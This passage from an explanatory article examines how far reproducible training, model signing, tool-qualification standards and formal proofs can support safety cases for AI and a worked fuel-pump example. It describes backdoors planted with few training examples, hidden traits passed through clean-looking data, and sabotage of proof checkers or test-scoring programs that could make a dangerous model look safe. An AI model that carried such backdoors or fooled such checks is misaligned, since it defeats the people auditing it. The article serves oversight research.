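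The researchers, at the company Gensyn, removed each of these differences. Their software uses one order for every sum and one rounding convention, sets extremely small numbers to zero everywhere, and calculates each random number from a seed and a position. They used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), which took 48 GPUs 29.5 days. Nobody could repeat the whole run on one ordinary computer, so they published a hash for each training step and designed an audit that covers one step at a time:

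1. The auditor starts from published weights and reconstructs the exact text that the cluster used in that step.
2. One machine repeats the work of all 48 GPUs in turn.
3. It combines their results in the same order as the cluster did.
4. It updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one.

Many volunteers could together check the whole run, which has roughly 85,000 steps of about 4.7 million tokens each. If somebody tampered with one step and auditors checked 850 at random, they would have only a 1% chance of catching it. Checking part of the run is therefore weak evidence that nobody made a small change, and Donaghy and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor with only a few training examples. They insist on exact matches for the same reason. Earlier methods accept weights that are only close, and a backdoor could fit within the tolerance. Every audit still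 depends on Gensyn's software library, which the company describes as proprietary.

Training this way cost about five times as much as with optimised PyTorch, so the company could afford to train on only a tenth of the text used for a comparable open model. Its model did worse on benchmarks.

Determinism adds less overhead when it only has to hold on a single type of hardware. According to *DASH* (2026), it can still reduce training speed by up to 37.9%, but better scheduling makes one of the slow parts up to 1.28 times faster. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 model already has a training system that is deterministic from end to end. This lets DeepSeek repeat its own work, but an outsider would need the training data and similar hardware. In November 2026, *CertiSum* (2026) described bit-identical training in a 4-bit number format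 on different platforms, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addressed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Hatta accepts that it is unrealistic to demand full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and checking samples of larger runs. Falling costs may change this, but secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Most leading developers do not publish their training data, and without it nobody outside the company can repeat even one training step.

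### What a signature on a model shows

Signing a model takes far fewer resources than rebuilding it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a model signing specification in 2025. The signer hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with either a Sigstore certificate or their own key. Anyone who downloads the model can then detect a changed, missing or added file.

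For the pump, the engineers could connect the theorem to the right weights by signing the network's files after the verifier had accepted them. The controller could refuse any other files, and remote attestation could confirm which files it had loaded. The signature would not cover the arithmetic that the controller performs with the weights. If somebody converted the weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers to save memory, the hash would change, and the engineers would need a new proof and a new signature.

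A signature also doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so a signed model may still contain a backdoor. The signer can attach claims about the training data, but users can't check them unless somebody repeats the training.

### Are weights like a compiler's binary?

Open-source licences assume that anyone can derive a program's binary from its published source by a known procedure. Hatta compares a model's weights to a binary and argues that this assumption fails for AI, because the data, code, random numbers, software and hardware jointly determine the weights. Nobody can audit a trillion parameters by reading them, so the only way to audit them is to confirm that the stated inputs produce the stated weights. Hatta therefore wants reproducible builds for AI models.

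Language models can also pass on a hidden trait through material that looks clean, as the compiler does in Thompson's trusting-trust attack. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, made a language model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained another copy of the original model on them. That copy came to favour owls too, although a reader would find nothing about owls in the numbers. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

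If a developer trained a model on such data and published everything, every step of an audit like Gensyn's would match. An audit can establish which data went into a model, but people may be unable to tell from the data what the model has learned. Donaghy and colleagues' claim that an audit lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" is therefore too strong.

A reproducible build shows less about a neural network's behaviour than about a binary's. A compiler's source code specifies what the compiler should do, and a programmer can work out from a given line how it will treat a given input. Training data and code can determine a network's weights down to the last bit, but nobody can work out from reading the data and code how the network will respond to a nearly full tank. A perfect rebuild would therefore show the engineers where the network came from, but they would still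 have to test its behaviour or prove properties of it.

The lack of source matters less for verification, because a verifier works directly on the weights. A proof that the network outputs at least m whenever the tank is nearly full holds even if nobody knows how the network was trained, provided that the verifier's model of the arithmetic matches the arithmetic the controller uses.

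## How much may a safety case claim on the strength of its tools?

A safety case for the pump would rely on a proof checker and a compiler for the controller's software. If it must also show that the tank will not overflow, it would rely on a network verifier too. Any of these tools may be faulty, so the engineers have to decide how far to trust each one's output. Aviation, process control and car-making had rules for deciding this long before AI models wrote proofs. The rules mostly grade a tool by what its errors could do and whether anyone would notice them.

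### Aircraft

Suppose the pump moves fuel in an airliner and a failure could cause a crash. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the pump's software is then level A, the strictest. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the rules separate tools that can put an error into the software, such as compilers, from tools that can only miss one. The rules give a tool a qualification level, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For a tool that can only miss errors, the level also depends on how much other checking the engineers skip because of its result. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives the levels in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

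| Software level | Tool can insert an error | Tool can miss an error, and engineers skip other checks because of it | Tool can miss an error, and the other checks remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At every level, the tool's users write down what they need it to do and test it in the environment where they will run it. TQL-4 adds a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its design, and evidence that it meets its requirements. At TQL-1, tests must also cover every function the tool uses from outside components, such as routines that allocate memory. The memory fault that Gopinathan's agent found in Lean's runtime was in a routine of this kind.

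A compiler for the fuel pump would therefore need TQL-1, while the proof checker would need only TQL-4 or TQL-5. The difference makes sense for ordinary projects, because DO-178C requires several layers of verification and another layer will probably catch what one tool misses. But when a proof of millions of lines is nearly all the evidence, the checker should get the same scrutiny as a compiler.

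Engineers can avoid qualifying a tool if they verify its output, and Pothon adds in *Dissimilar tools* that they may use other tools to verify it. A team can therefore use an ordinary compiler if it checks the resulting binary thoroughly enough. Running several proof checkers follows the same principle, but a regulator would want to know how different the checkers are, since two accepted the same false proof in July 2026.

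DO-330 also has a rule about tools that build other tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that the rule applies from TQL-1 to TQL-4. If a tool could introduce an error into the tool being qualified, it must be qualified to the same level unless someone verifies its output. Qualifying a compiler therefore involves considering the compiler that built it, which is the closest these standards come to a rule about bootstrapping. But the rule does not apply at TQL-5, the level of most proof checkers, so an airline supplier could use such a checker without considering how its developers compiled it.

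### Factories and cars

If the pump is in a chemical plant, the engineers will probably work under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. EL-Sayed (2024) describes the standard's three classes of tool in *IEC 61508*. A text editor is in class T1 because it contributes nothing to the running program. A proof checker is in T2, which covers tools that may fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A compiler is in T3. Engineers have to justify their choice of tools, and for T3 they also need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification. They record which T2 and T3 tools they used and qualify each new version.

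EL-Sayed criticises the standard because it does not demand more of tools when the system is more dangerous, and because it does not require analysis of the harm a tool's errors could do. The third edition should improve on this. In the draft that EL-Sayed presented, a compiler for the most critical functions needs the highest of four grades of confidence if its users have no good way to detect its errors, but only the lowest if they would see the errors directly in its output. A tool that looks for defects needs the third grade in the first case and the lowest in the second. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

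The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, already works this way. Engineers judge whether an error in the tool could violate a safety requirement and how likely they are to prevent or detect it, and these two judgments give a tool confidence level (TCL). According to Siemens, which sells tools to carmakers, tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need further qualification, but tools at TCL1 do not. The level applies to a particular use of the tool, so the same checker could be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another. Engineers can qualify a tool by testing it, by evaluating how its developers work, by showing that the developers followed a safety standard, or by pointing to a long record of successful use.

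A record of use is weaker evidence than it sounds. EL-Sayed calculates how long software must run without failing before engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million hours, roughly what the lowest safety integrity level requires. If failures occur at random, the time t satisfies

0.95 = 1 − e^(−t/1,000,000),

so t is about 3 million hours, or over 340 years on one machine. The next level takes ten times as long. For a proof checker, the natural unit is the proof, so a claim of one wrong verdict in a million would need about 3 million verdicts that somebody knew to be right. Even that would cover only the kinds of proof in the record. Lean's kernel had years of heavy use behind it when it accepted the false refutation of Collatz.

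### Accidents and sabotage

None of the three standards appears to require a reproducible build, or a toolchain that starts from a small seed. Aviation has some of the practices that reproducible builds need. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), developers list the hardware and software they used in a form that helps others reproduce the environment. Before an official test, an inspector verifies that the staff retrieved the right files from storage and followed the approved build instructions. However, the inspector watches one build and does not compare the result with a second build made elsewhere.

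These rules mainly address honest mistakes. The IEC states that the IEC 61508 series sets no requirements of its own for malicious action, apart from the analysis of hazards and risks, and it refers readers to separate security standards. A plant's safety engineers and security engineers may therefore work from different documents, and they can easily overlook a tampered compiler if each team assumes the other has dealt with it.

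Nuclear regulators have linked the two subjects more closely. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes a common position on safety-critical software, and the document's security requirements explicitly cover software tools and the supply chain. One suggested measure is to compare software with an independently stored original. This would expose a later substitution, but not tampering before the original was stored.

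The common position also warns that a qualified tool's faults may cause several systems to fail together, and that certification may not give enough confidence without independent checks of the tool's output. For the most critical systems, operators need a special justification to use a compiler's output without further review, including evidence that the compiler preserves the meaning of its input. CakeML's theorem is such evidence, and the comparison of seL4's binary with its source could serve as the review. Where practicable, independent assessors should use different tools from the developers. The common position also requires evidence that a formal method has already succeeded in a comparable application, which a recent kernel such as con-leche could hardly supply, however good its proof.

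### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on older industries, where engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. This is harder for AI developers, because they change models, libraries and test programs far more often than industrial plants replace equipment, and every change to a tool can make some of the evidence out of date.

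*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) proposes that companies include safety cases in their safety policies, and reports that no frontier developer had yet published one. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, was working on them at the time. In October 2025, Anthropic came closer with a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low.

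Many of the proposed arguments rely on tests, so the tools that matter most to them are the programs that run the tests and score the answers. If a scoring program marked correct answers as wrong, a dangerous model could look harmless, which would affect the safety case in the same way as a checker accepting a false proof. AI developers appear to have no counterpart to DO-330 for these programs. One inexpensive precaution would be to run the tests on a model known to have the dangerous ability and check that they detect it, much as Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples for network verifiers to find.

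*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a place to record doubts about tools. Using an example about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, it works through defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim in the case might be false, and ranks them so that engineers know which to investigate first. It leaves dependencies between defeaters to later work, but these are the main difficulty for tools. A compromised library that every test program uses is one defeater, but it could undermine all the test results at once, including those the safety case presents as independent.

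### Proofs about the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal of replacing much of the testing with proof. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to it. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. ARIA, a British research agency, has funded work in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme.

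The theorem c(p) ≤ L needs no model of the world, but a proof that the tank never overflows does. Let q be the flow into the tank and r(c) the flow that the pump removes at command c. The engineers might assume that

q ≤ Q and r(c) ≥ Q for every c ≥ m.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network proposes at least m whenever the tank is more than 90% full, and that m is below the limit L. In that range, the pump removes at least as much as comes in, so the level cannot rise. The controller must also react before the last tenth of the tank fills. The argument is valid, but a storm could bring in more than Q, a worn pump could remove less than assumed, or a sensor could report 60% when the tank is full. A proof checker could not detect any of these problems, because it takes the two inequalities as assumptions.

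Critics regard this as the proposal's main weakness. Andrew Dickson argues in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will cover, at best, rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods. Nuclear regulators had the same worry about formal methods in general. ONR's common position points out that mathematics can establish validity only against a reference, which may fail to reflect what safety requires.

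*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly anticipates this criticism. The model does not have to be complete, and it should exaggerate the dangers where possible, for example by setting Q well above any recorded flood. The guarantee can also cover a set of models if engineers cannot agree on one. This is a good answer for a tank, because engineers have understood its physics for centuries. It is much less convincing for an AI model that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a reliable model of how they will react, and it is hard to know what a cautious exaggeration would be. So the critics are probably right about general-purpose AI, but the method could work well for pumps, power grids and other systems with known limits.

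### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety case may conclude that the probability of harm is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of harm if the argument is sound. The probability that the public should care about also includes the cases in which the argument is flawed:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound).

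Here "sound" means that the assumptions are adequate and the reasoning has no serious mistake. To see the effect, take some illustrative figures for the pump. The safety case gives a probability of 10⁻⁶. The chance that the argument is unsound is 10⁻³, and the chance of harm in that case is 10⁻², which is low because a pump with a faulty proof may still work properly. The total is

10⁻⁶ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

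which is eleven times the figure in the safety case. Improving the analysis until its own figure fell to zero would lower the total by only 9%. Halving the chance of an unsound argument would lower it by about 45%.

A one in 1,000 chance of error may even be too optimistic for arguments that people write and check by hand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which put the risk of a catastrophe below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The analysis had around 30 steps, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the analysis. They corrected it, and the estimated risk remained tiny.

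Ord and colleagues separate three sources of error: the background theory, the model of the particular system, and the calculations. Machine-checked proof greatly reduces errors in the calculations, but in the tank example it would not correct a wrong value of Q. Even a proof checker with a perfect record could therefore leave most of P(unsound) unchanged, and a safety case that claims 10⁻⁶ because "the proof is machine-checked" has addressed only one of the three sources of error.

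A safety case can support a low figure even though every argument might be flawed, if it combines arguments that fail for different reasons. Suppose the pump also has a mechanical relief valve that prevents the harm 99 times in 100, whatever the software does. The total falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, well below the original claim. The valve's designer doesn't have to know whether the danger would come from a kernel bug, a bad compiler or a storm. The improvement is this large only if the valve's failures are unrelated to the software's, so a valve controlled by the same computer would add much less.

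### Sabotage in the sum

Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside, but a safety case that depends on software tools must account for it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the chance of a random fault in the checker's build is 10⁻⁵ and is part of the 10⁻³ above. If such a fault has a 10⁻² chance of causing harm, it contributes 10⁻⁷ to the total, or about 1%. Sabotage of the same probability, by someone who wants the pump to fail and knows how to cause the failure, may have a chance of harm close to 1. Replacing the random fault with this sabotage therefore adds about 10⁻⁵ and nearly doubles the total.

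The difference arises because a random fault rarely coincides with a dangerous design, while an attacker chooses the false proof to fit one. An attacker can also target the relief valve, or wait until the tool has built up a good record. If many plants use the same checker, one tampered copy could affect them all, so adding up the plants' risks as if unrelated would be falsely reassuring.

Engineers can test for random faults and count them, but they have no public data from which to calculate the probability of sabotage. Published incidents are a poor guide, because most of the attackers were trying to steal passwords, and nobody knows how many attempts to sabotage proof checkers have gone unnoticed.

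Perhaps the best relevant record is Ayer's, which covers more than 2,600 rebuilt releases of the Go toolchain with no mismatch. This supports a claim, by the same reasoning as for hours of use, that fewer than about one release in 900 is tampered with, at 95% confidence. That limit is over 100 times higher than the 10⁻⁵ in the example. It also concerns a different program and treats attacks as random, whereas attackers choose their targets partly by value. A proof checker becomes more worth attacking as more decisions depend on it, so even a reliable past figure could soon be too low.

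Engineers who cannot estimate the probability of sabotage should say so in the safety case, because leaving it out in effect sets it to zero. They can still calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. In the example, if the plant can accept a total probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of sabotage can be at most about 9 × 10⁻⁶. A regulator can then judge whether the measures against tampering are likely to keep it below that limit.

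### Specifications or builds first?

Many engineers would spend their next month on the specification rather than the compiler, and for a system like the pump, the evidence supports that choice. Wrong assumptions are common, as are formal statements that fall short of the intended theorem, as in some of OpenAI's 722 papers. Both can occur without an attacker. No known incident has involved a tampered proof checker. If the specification accounts for 90% of the chance that an argument is unsound and the build for 1%, a perfect build will barely reduce that chance.

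The case for reproducible builds is that this ratio may not last. When people wrote proofs and tools slowly, many of them read the code, and their mistakes were at least partly independent. As AI models write more of both, fewer people may read either, and one model's mistakes or hidden tendencies could appear in both a proof and the tool that checks it. Nobody has found this in a safety proof, but shared authorship already exists, since Claude worked on both the Riemann proof and con-leche. A trustworthy build cannot make the authors independent, but without one, reviewing the checker's source is of little use.

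A wrong value of Q endangers one tank, while a bad checker could affect every safety case that relies on it. Each plant's engineers are therefore right to put their own specification first, but someone still needs to secure the build. Every plant has to develop its own specification, whereas a few rebuilders could check a widely used proof checker once per release for all its users.
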